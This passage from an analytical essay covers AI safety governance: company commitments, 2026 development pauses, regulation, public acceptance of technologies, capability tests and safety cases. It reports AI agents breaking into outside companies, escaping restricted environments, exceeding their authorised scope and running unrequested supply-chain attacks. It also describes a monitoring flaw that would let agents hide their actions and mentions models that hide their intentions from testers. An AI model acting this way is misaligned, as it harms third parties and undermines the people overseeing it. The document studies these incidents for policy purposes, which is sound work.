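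The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Scores varied even more across individual practices than across companies.

| Practice | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what the model can do | 16 |
| Reporting uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
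| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Testing for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Giving trust and safety teams real authority or resources | 2 |
| A programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Helping citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Reporting what a model can do also advertises it, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on this practice to market forces. Warnings about unsuitable uses cost little and probably help the company avoid blame when something goes wrong. Most of the practices lower in the table cost money or limit what managers can do, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if companies adopt the practices that benefit them.

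Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section says 22.9 percent, but the company scores it describes are consistent only with the lower figure.) A zero means only that the team found no public evidence, and companies have a good reason not to describe their defences, since doing so could help an attacker. The 92 percent average for marking AI-generated images and sound is also misleading, because half of the companies don't make models that produce either and passed automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent.

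The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41 percent. The forum may help its members comply, since it publishes technical reports on how to do so. Its members are also large companies that attract a lot of scrutiny and can afford staff to document what they do.

The White House had asked for the commitments, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether a company acted because of the request or would have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can see what changed as a result.

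The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assesses companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, all nine did badly on preparing for catastrophic risks.

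These grades depend partly on how much companies disclose. Alibaba and the three companies that failed did not answer the institute's survey, and Mistral said the framework doesn't suit how it develops models, which people can download and modify. The index is itself outside pressure, since the Future of Life Institute publishes it to make companies worry about their reputations, because competition may otherwise reward profit over safety. So far the pressure seems to have had uneven effects. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest edition, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

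### Pledges that companies took back

The experts who graded the companies also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, first published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic was to pause if a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

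A company that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do stands to lose the most when they are close behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts that this is also when companies will cut the most precautions. The new policy therefore removes the pledge in the circumstances where it would have done the most to slow a race.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need several companies or governments to act together.

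An executive has an interest in believing that restraint requires coordination, because this excuses his company from slowing down alone. But the claim also makes it harder for the industry to argue that it can look after safety by itself. Amodei's essay is reasonable evidence that at least one leading developer does not expect to slow down much on its own.

An agreement among the leading companies might not last either. *Assuming misaligned AI is a risk, is technical AI alignment enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier attempt to limit the harm from deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings). The writer, who worked on it, recalls that it succeeded for a few years with all the major organisations and most of the relevant research groups. Then newcomers such as EleutherAI and Stability AI provided the capabilities that others had held back. The writer accepts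 that they may have had good reasons, since the same tools can also help people. This is one participant's recollection, but the problem is general, because new companies usually have to follow existing laws but aren't bound by a norm that earlier developers adopted.

### The pauses of 2026

Within two months of the experts' criticism, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the four companies that had weakened their pledges, had paused some of their work. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The table lists the main acts of restraint that year and what preceded each.

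| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a few trusted organisations | The company judged that Mythos could expose security flaws to attackers |
| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | The breaches of three organisations |
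| September | OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited access to the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August. By then the Hugging Face attack had been public for a month, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had begun an inquiry into several AI companies, although this was not public until September. A Senate inquiry into the attack followed in early September. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the August pause was voluntary.

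The September pause looks a little more voluntary. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore started on 20 September, the day of the incident, before the press had reported it, so news coverage of this incident can't have caused it. But the two inquiries were already under way, and the company must have expected that a second escape would eventually become public.

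The incidents also gave the companies selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose agents attack other firms may face lawsuits and lose customers, so better containment saves it money as well as protecting everyone else. A company that cared only about profit might well have paused in September without any regulator. GPT-6.1 Astra's developer also had a commercial reason to shelve it despite the lost revenue, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product.

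A company's restraint over a danger that nobody outside it knew about would be better evidence. Outsiders seldom hear of such cases, so the public record probably understates how often they happen. The closest known case is the limited release of Mythos. NDTV reports that Anthropic restricted access in early April because of what the model could reveal to attackers. The government first stepped in on 12 June, when it barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, and it lifted the ban on 30 June. So Anthropic held back before any government order or known accident. But restricting access also served its own interests, since it would have suffered badly if criminals had used Mythos in a major attack, and a limited release costs a company less than no release at all.

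During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression program, and the company fixed them before training resumed. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had separately found several more weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the nonprofits that it had patched everything that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this, so the public may have to trust a company's account of its repairs even when it invites inspectors in.

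The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that companies will accept a delay of about eleven days to repair a fault they understand, at least after an embarrassing accident. But they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year over a fault it did not know how to repair while its rivals carried on, which is the situation the abandoned pledges were meant for.

### A voluntary accord and binding laws

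On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it followed a run of incidents at three of the companies and creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company promises four things:

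- controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they stay aligned, during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that somebody fixes the problems.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced in December that the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

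Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and names no common auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. One company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and publish a favourable report. Another could pay for a thorough review, and both would have kept their promise. Desai's own firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. Like OpenAI's vague promise of 20 percent to the Superalignment team, the accord's audit commitment is hard to break because its terms are undefined.

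Governments can also weaken their requests before companies respond. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking for a month of access to advanced models before their release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The European Union, New York and Illinois (through SB 315) have imposed legal duties on AI companies. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers of these models must test them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the largest risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack. This last duty covers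 the kind of security for which Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans and tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours. This law and the European one both require companies to look for dangers and report accidents, but neither prescribes a particular way to align a model.

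The size of the penalty affects whether a law changes what a company does. In the earlier example, a method costs a company $10 million and saves it only $5 million in losses of its own. If the law required the method and the company had annual revenue of $20 billion, also an invented figure, it could be fined up to $600 million, because the EU Act's largest fine for these duties is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a 1 percent chance of that fine has an expected cost of $6 million. Adding the $5 million in losses brings the expected cost of leaving the method out to $11 million, so the company would do better to adopt it.

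In New York the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company certain to pay the first fine would lose $6 million by not adopting the method, which is less than the $10 million it would spend to adopt it. Fines for several violations could add up, and the bad publicity might cost more than the fine. The accord has no fines, so the only pressure on companies comes from publicity and the threat of later legislation.

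This calculation depends on regulators noticing violations and acting on them, which is uncertain with laws this new. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found little evidence about whether voluntary or mandatory policies work better. Mistral's failing grade in July 2026 came too early to show whether companies comply with binding law when they risk a fine. The company is French, and the EU Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

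## Whether public rejection has stopped technologies judged safe

Even a law that makes companies use a safety method cannot make the public accept it. If Abiri is right that people resist an authority they do not recognise, however well its systems work, then some past technologies that experts judged safe should have failed because the public rejected them. A case supports his claim only if experts judged the technology safe before it failed, and if it failed because of public rejection rather than cost or a technical fault.

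### Yucca Mountain and Onkalo

Nuclear waste is a useful test because a repository is a safety measure. Spent fuel stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years, and a country that does not bury it must keep it in pools and casks on the surface. In World Nuclear News' *How are geological repository projects progressing?*, a director at the International Atomic Energy Agency calls deep burial "technically feasible and demonstrably safe".

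In 1982 the US Congress told the Department of Energy to find a site for a nuclear waste repository. In 1987 it ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Nevada's governor vetoed the site, but Congress overrode the veto in 2002. The department applied for a licence in 2008, after spending nearly $15 billion, and asked to withdraw the application in March 2010. Gaffigan (2011), in *Nuclear Waste*, told Congress that the department had given no technical or safety reason for withdrawing. The department said that the people of Nevada did not accept the repository and that no plan could work without public acceptance. CGEP, an energy policy centre at Columbia University, attributes much of the state's hostility to the 1987 decision and says this hostility led to the end of federal funding.

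It is not entirely clear whether experts had judged Yucca Mountain safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not finished its review when the department gave up. A court made it resume, and its staff completed the review in January 2015, five years after politics had stopped the project. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Licensing Yucca Mountain*, the staff found that the application met the requirements, except that the department lacked certain rights to land and water. But opponents had also filed about 300 objections that the licensing judges agreed to hear and never heard, and NRC (2015) pointed out that finishing the review was not a decision to allow construction.

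In Finland, the law gave the host municipality a veto that nobody could override. Posiva, a company owned by two electricity producers, proposed to bury their spent nuclear fuel at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, and the council voted in favour in 2000. The government licensed construction in 2015, and Rosendahl's *Finland approves underground nuclear waste storage plan* reported at the time that local people had accepted the project. The repository, called Onkalo, received its operating licence on 22 October 2026. Posiva still has to finish tests before it can bury any fuel, and it has not given an opening date, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026).

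Even with local consent, the Finnish repository had to pass a substantive safety review. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reported that the regulator took longer than planned, partly because it had found uncertainties in the case for long-term safety. The regulator was satisfied only in August 2026.

The two places also differed in ways unrelated to consent. Eurajoki already had reactors, which brought it jobs and tax revenue, and Onkalo will take 6,500 tonnes of waste from Finland's own power stations. Nevada had no nuclear power station and was to receive 70,000 tonnes, nearly all of it from other states. Residents of Eurajoki might have accepted Onkalo even without a veto, and Nevadans might have refused Yucca Mountain even if Congress had sought their consent.

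Meanwhile the American waste has stayed where it was. By 2011 the government had paid power companies $956 million in damages for failing to collect their spent fuel on time. More than 95,000 tonnes have now accumulated around the country, according to *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026).

### Twenty-four searches for a site

The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Designing a Process for Selecting a Site for a Deep-Mined, Geologic Repository* (2015) offers better evidence than any pair of cases. It compares 24 attempts in ten countries to site a nuclear waste repository, or an underground laboratory that might lead to one. The table below leaves out the United States because several of its entries are stages of a single search. It groups the other 16 attempts by whether the organisers sought volunteer communities, and shows how each stood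 in 2015.

| | Site chosen | Failed or suspended | Still under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for volunteers | 3 (Finland, France, Sweden) | 3 (France, Japan, United Kingdom) | 1 (Canada) |
| Did not | 0 | 7 (four in Germany, one each in France, Sweden and Switzerland) | 2 (China, Switzerland) |

Geology caused only one of the ten failures, in Switzerland. Public and political opposition ended or suspended seven. In Japan only one township volunteered, and its voters then removed the mayor who had put it forward. In England two borough councils wanted to continue, but the county council above them withdrew. This is strong evidence that a lack of acceptance can block a project that engineers believe they can carry out safely.

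The evidence that seeking consent prevents public rejection from blocking a site is weaker. All three successes among the 13 finished attempts came from searches for volunteers. If the approach made no difference, that would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time. But the attempts are not independent, because countries usually turned to volunteers after an earlier search had collapsed. By then they also had more experience and better geological data. France and Sweden are the most persuasive examples, because each failed without volunteers and then succeeded with them. But France failed again when it looked for a volunteer to host a second laboratory, in granite. The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board concludes that seeking consent can lead to a site but "does not offer any guarantee".

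It is also unclear whether the communities that volunteered thought the government had the right to decide where waste should go. The French communities that came forward had few other prospects for development, and town leaders in Carlsbad, New Mexico, invited the government to bury waste from weapons production nearby because the area needed the money. A town that accepts a repository for the jobs may still doubt the government's right to choose the site. In that case, compensation secured the site more than social legitimacy did.

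The American government is now offering such bargains openly. Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’* reports that 26 states applied to host "campuses" for nuclear fuel and waste, which could together bring nearly 25,000 jobs. In July 2026 the department reached preliminary agreements with five of them. West Virginia also applied but dropped out. Homeland Security Newswire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse* reports that the state had offered a quarry near Harpers Ferry before telling residents or local officials, who objected when they found out. A state's consent, like a borough's in England, is not enough if another level of government or the neighbors can still refuse.

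A veto like Finland's would probably not have persuaded Nevada to accept the repository. It would have let Nevada refuse in the late 1980s, before the department had spent most of the $15 billion, and the department could then have looked elsewhere. Much of the value of asking for consent may come from finding a willing host rather than persuading a reluctant one. This does not carry over well to AI, because a repository needs only one willing town out of hundreds, while a national AI regulator also has to operate among citizens who reject it.

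### A crop, a balloon and an exam algorithm

Other well-known cases vary more in how sound the technology was and in how far the public was responsible for the result.

| Case | What experts had concluded | What opponents did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop announced in 2000 | Food regulators in four countries raised no safety objection in 2017 and 2018, and the Philippines allowed farmers to grow it in 2021 | Protesters destroyed a trial field in 2013; farming and environmental groups later went to court | A Philippine appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024 |
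| SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight from the stratosphere | The first flight would release nothing, and later ones at most about 2 kilograms of mineral dust | The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups objected in February 2021 | The organisers called off the flight in March 2021, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 |
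| The algorithm that set England's school-leaving grades in 2020 | Ofqual, the exams regulator, judged its own method the fairest available | Pupils, parents and teachers protested when the results came out | The government dropped it four days later |

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A shortage of this vitamin blinds hundreds of thousands of children every year, so a long delay could do great harm. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be much use, and a later one gave poor yields in trials, so breeders had to switch to another. Supporters still blame activists for most of the delay, but public rejection explains the 2024 ruling against the rice much better than it explains the twenty years of delay before it. The judges thought the scientific evidence of the rice's safety was still in dispute, so even in 2024 they were not banning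 a crop they accepted as safe.

The public has rejected genetically modified crops in some places, but not everywhere. Farmers plant them on about 200 million hectares worldwide. Most European countries refuse to grow them, but Europe imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

SCoPEx is the closest of these cases to safety research, because it was an experiment and not a product. It was meant to show how particles behave in the stratosphere, in case governments one day wanted to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The objectors opposed the technology that the research might lead to, and had little fear of the instrument balloon itself. They also complained that nobody had consulted them about a flight over their land. Harvard's advisory committee recommended that the team wait until it had talked to people in Sweden. The objections clearly stopped the flight, but they don't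 fully explain why the project ended three years later, by which time its lead scientist had turned to other research.

The exam algorithm, often cited as a legitimacy failure, was also a bad way to grade individuals. After the pandemic forced England to cancel its exams, Ofqual combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results, and lowered nearly 40 percent of the grades teachers had predicted. An outstanding pupil could therefore lose a grade because no earlier pupil at their school had done as well. Very small classes mostly kept their teachers' generous predictions, which favoured private schools. The protesters had noticed a real defect, but the replacement had faults too. Relying on teachers' predictions raised the share of top grades from about 25 percent the year before to about 38 percent.

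### How the cases were chosen

Writers on legitimacy tend to choose cases like these because the technologies failed, which makes it difficult to say how common such failures are. Suppose experts judge 200 technologies safe and the public blocks ten. Someone who studies only those ten will find public opposition every time and may conclude that acceptance is nearly always decisive. But the chance of a block was only 5 percent, and calculating that requires counting the 190 that people adopted without much fuss. It would also help to count the unsafe technologies that people accepted for decades, such as leaded petrol and asbestos.

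The comparison of repository searches avoids part of this problem because it includes successes as well as failures. Opposition played a part in nine of the ten failures. But all the searches concern a single technology, one that psychologists find people dread more than almost any other, so they give little reason to expect a similar rate for software.

Rejection can also prevent anyone from finding out whether the technology was safe. Nobody ever ruled on the 300 objections to Yucca Mountain, and SCoPEx never released its dust, so supporters can keep calling these projects safe with little risk of being proved wrong. Around 1970 the American government planned to bury nuclear waste in a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, and many people in the state objected. Geologists then found that water might reach the waste through the area's many old oil and gas wells. If politicians had cancelled the plan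 before geologists found this, people might now cite Lyons as a sound project stopped by public fear.

Some people also oppose repositories for economic reasons. Wine growers in southern France helped to defeat one proposed repository because they thought it would taint their wine's reputation, and people in the Las Vegas casino business feared that an accident on a waste train would scare away tourists. Even a safe repository can reduce a hotel's bookings if guests are afraid of it, so a hotel owner can oppose it without misunderstanding the science or denying the government's authority. Public hearings will do little for such an owner, but insurance against lost income might help a good deal.

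### Distrust of AI and use of AI

Surveys find that many Americans are uneasy about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10 percent were more excited. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2026 NBC News poll in which American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, which is very unpopular.

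People nevertheless use AI more and more. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 1.2 billion by September 2026. A survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 66 percent used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it.

These answers do not contradict each other. A student can fear what AI will do to the job market and still want help with an essay, and one student giving up ChatGPT would not save anyone's job. So growing use does not show that people accept AI companies' right to make decisions for everyone. But it is strong evidence against the prediction that distrust stops deployment, because the number of users tripled over these nineteen months while distrust was common. Resistance may come later, as it did with social media, but it would then have to overcome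 the habits of more than a billion people.

Data centres are easier to stop, because a company needs permission to build one and a town council can refuse. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security firm, calculated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects by March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause may owe as much to a shortage of electricity as to public feeling, and residents who fight a data centre often complain about power bills, water and noise, as they might about a steelworks. Transformer nonetheless counts these residents as part of a wider populist backlash against the AI industry, along with Senator Bernie Sanders and young people with large online followings.

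#### Safety research and safety rules

Hardly any of this resistance is aimed at safety research. Residents who block a data centre leave less computing power for everyone, including safety researchers, but they are not rejecting a safety method. Many people would welcome more safety work. In a Gallup survey of just over 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Public distrust of AI could therefore make safety measures easier to adopt. At Yucca Mountain, by contrast, people distrusted the safety measure itself.

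Supporters of AI safety disagree about how far they can rely on this goodwill. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he is wary of taking the argument about extinction to a mass audience. He worries that a popular movement would campaign for things that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, and neglect the largest dangers. He also fears it might damage experts' credibility and the existing vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up. Polls give both some support. Most people favour rules, as Leicht says, but extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, so legislators who follow public opinion may well write rules about other concerns.

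Most technical safety research takes place inside a company or university and needs no outside permission, so the public has little opportunity to block it. The research most at risk is the kind that resembles the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, some researchers train a model to deceive people in order to learn how to detect deception. The public might well object to that after a year in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers. Even if the model were as harmless as Harvard's balloon, the objection would be much the same as the Saami Council's, that the experiment brings closer a technology they do not want at all.

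## What technical research and governance supply to each other

Researchers can supply regulators with tests, and governments can supply researchers with money and access to models. These exchanges are the most direct evidence that technical research and governance are complements. For example, regulators can use the results of training a model to deceive people, even though such research might alarm the public, because nobody can enforce a rule against deceptive AI without a way to detect deception.

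### From a legal threshold to a test

Technical AI governance is the engineering that regulators need, and Reuel and colleagues describe three ways it can help them. It can identify a problem that needs a rule, as when engineers who follow progress in video generation warn that convincing deepfakes are coming. It can inform a choice between rules, such as whether companies should have to register their models or only disclose facts about them. It can make a rule easier to enforce. For example, if auditors could test a model reliably without seeing its internal workings, they could check more companies.

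The paper sorts the unsolved problems by the capacity each would provide.

| Capacity | What people could do with it | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find out what a system can do and what harm it might cause | Making tests reliable |
| Access | Study a system or its data from outside the company | Sharing private datasets without exposing personal information |
| Verification | Check what a company claims | Confirming where a chip is |
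| Security | Protect models and data from theft and tampering | Preventing the theft of a model |
| Operationalisation | Turn a principle or a law into technical requirements | Correcting a model that is already in use |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Follow changes across the industry | Predicting what AI will do next |

Reuel and colleagues call many of these tools hypothetical and don't claim that anyone can build them. Some of the aims also conflict, since giving outsiders more access to a model makes it harder to protect from theft. None of this work aims directly at making systems safer, so a donor who supports an alignment laboratory shouldn't assume that its research will help regulators much.

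Suppose a law requires strict security for any model that succeeds at least half the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. To apply this law, a regulator needs a set of tasks, a record of how long skilled people take on each, and enough attempts by the model to estimate its success rate at different task lengths. METR, one of the nonprofits that examined OpenAI's safeguards, measures AI systems in roughly this way, mostly on software tasks. It fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of increasing length to find the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes.

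By 2026, METR's test could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR could therefore tell a regulator that Mythos was far more capable than GPT-4, but not whether it had passed a 40-hour threshold.

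Another invented example shows why. Suppose the longest tasks in the test take 16 hours and a model completes 70 percent of them. Its success rate would reach 50 percent at 64 hours if it fell by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubled, and at 32 hours if it fell by 20. The law would apply only in the first case. The test has no tasks longer than 16 hours, so it can't settle which rate is right. With only ten 16-hour tasks, chance alone could also easily move the 70 percent by 14 points.

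A model can also cross the law's threshold without changing, if the statistics behind its estimated horizon change. In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, lowering its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut would take a model from 45 hours to 36, and the law would no longer cover it.

METR did not design its measurements as a legal test, and it has published their limits. A legislature could choose a threshold that METR can measure, such as 12 hours. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about that level in February 2026, so the law would soon cover every leading model and no longer distinguish the most dangerous ones. The EU's AI Act uses computing power, which is much easier to measure but only loosely related to danger.

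This is good evidence that technical research and governance complement each other, at least for measurement. A reliable 40-hour test would interest researchers and companies that want to show off their models even without the law, but under the law it would also determine which models need protection from theft. The test would also make the law more effective, because a company could no longer escape it by disputing the number.

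### Safety cases

A regulator can avoid depending on a single number by asking for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so missing evidence counts against the developer, whereas under a threshold rule the regulator has to show that a model is dangerous.

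Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the main arguments a developer could make. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able, the developer's controls may be strong enough to stop it even if it tries. If the controls are not strong enough, the developer can still argue that the model would not try. (Clymer and colleagues add that developers might one day rely on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers.)

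Inability is the easiest to show, but only with a hard enough test, so METR's difficulty would also weaken a safety case. Once models pass the hardest available tasks, the developer has to rely on controls or on the model's good behaviour, and research on both is unfinished. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide to the research the American defence research agency wants from universities, says that results from today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in the real world. A capable agent may also recognise that it is being tested. The agency therefore wants tests that change as they run, with their results forming one part of a broader case that includes interpretability, monitoring and containment.

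Combining several arguments helps less if they can fail together. Suppose a developer estimates a 10 percent chance that its model will try to escape and a 10 percent chance that its containment will fail. If the two are unrelated, the chance of an escape is 1 percent. But a model clever enough to hide its intentions from testers may also be clever enough to find flaws in its containment, and then the chance could be close to 10 percent. A reviewer needs technical research to judge which figure is more accurate.

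In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. That year's accidents at OpenAI happened during testing and training, so a requirement that applied only at release would have come too late for them. The statement deserves some weight because the rule would slow OpenAI down, but it would also slow its rivals, and a company with a large safety staff can produce a long safety case more easily than a new competitor can.

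The sceptic who called compulsory reviews security theatre would ask who knows how to judge such a case. If regulators insisted on a convincing argument, they would in effect ban further training, which some people want, because nobody yet knows how to make one. If they accepted a weak argument, the requirement would produce only paperwork. Regulators can pass careful developers and fail careless ones only if researchers get better at measuring what models can do and whether the controls on them work.

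### What Britain bought

Governments can give researchers access to models as well as money. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before companies release them. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its anti-hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of the simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. An earlier OpenAI model did the same in 6.3 percent of runs. Ordinary customers get GPT-6 Astra with the filters on.

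Few university teams could have run this experiment, because it required the unreleased model and OpenAI's agreement to remove the filters. No British law obliged OpenAI to help, but the company was willing to trust a competent public body. This arrangement is governance in the broad sense, but it is easier to lose than a legal right of inspection. A private funder is now trying to get similar access by another route. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million for arranging supervised inspections between rival AI companies to check for dangers such as agents escaping from their restricted environments.

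The institute also funds outside alignment research through the Alignment Project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported the fund's launch in 2025 and noted that another British agency, ARIA, was already spending £59 million on a single safety programme. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* invited researchers from many disciplines to apply for grants of roughly £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing power. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects had to address either how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. Solving these problems would supply much of what a safety case lacks.

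By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 grants, averaging about £450,000. Fewer than one application in 13 succeeded. This suggests that many researchers outside AI companies would work on alignment if someone paid them, although it doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good.

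It is harder to say how much of this research exists because of governance. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the institute lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders among the other backers. All of them could have paid researchers directly. The government contributed some of the money, chose the problems, and provided a process for judging 800 proposals. That process is valuable if good grantmakers are as scarce as recruiters claim. In Canada, for example, the national AI safety institute's research programme paid for the work of two researchers at an Alberta institute, according to Amii (2026), who were among four people in the country whose projects joined the fund.

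The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the fund as a growing international effort, and the institute expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. Few of the projects have had time to produce much, so the fund can be judged only by the questions it chose.

The UK AI Security Institute also funds society's defences. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, to protect systems such as hospitals, transport and financial markets from AI failures. A single company can offer far more. Manifund's bulletin reports that in October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

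### AI Forge

The American programme AI Forge starts from DARPA's argument that companies neglect the AI problems most important to national security because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This matches the earlier calculation of private and public losses.

DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation and a government office for AI standards. Universities do the research and get access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power that few of them could afford. The standards office is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST says the commerce secretary re-established it under a new name in June 2025. By November 2026, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

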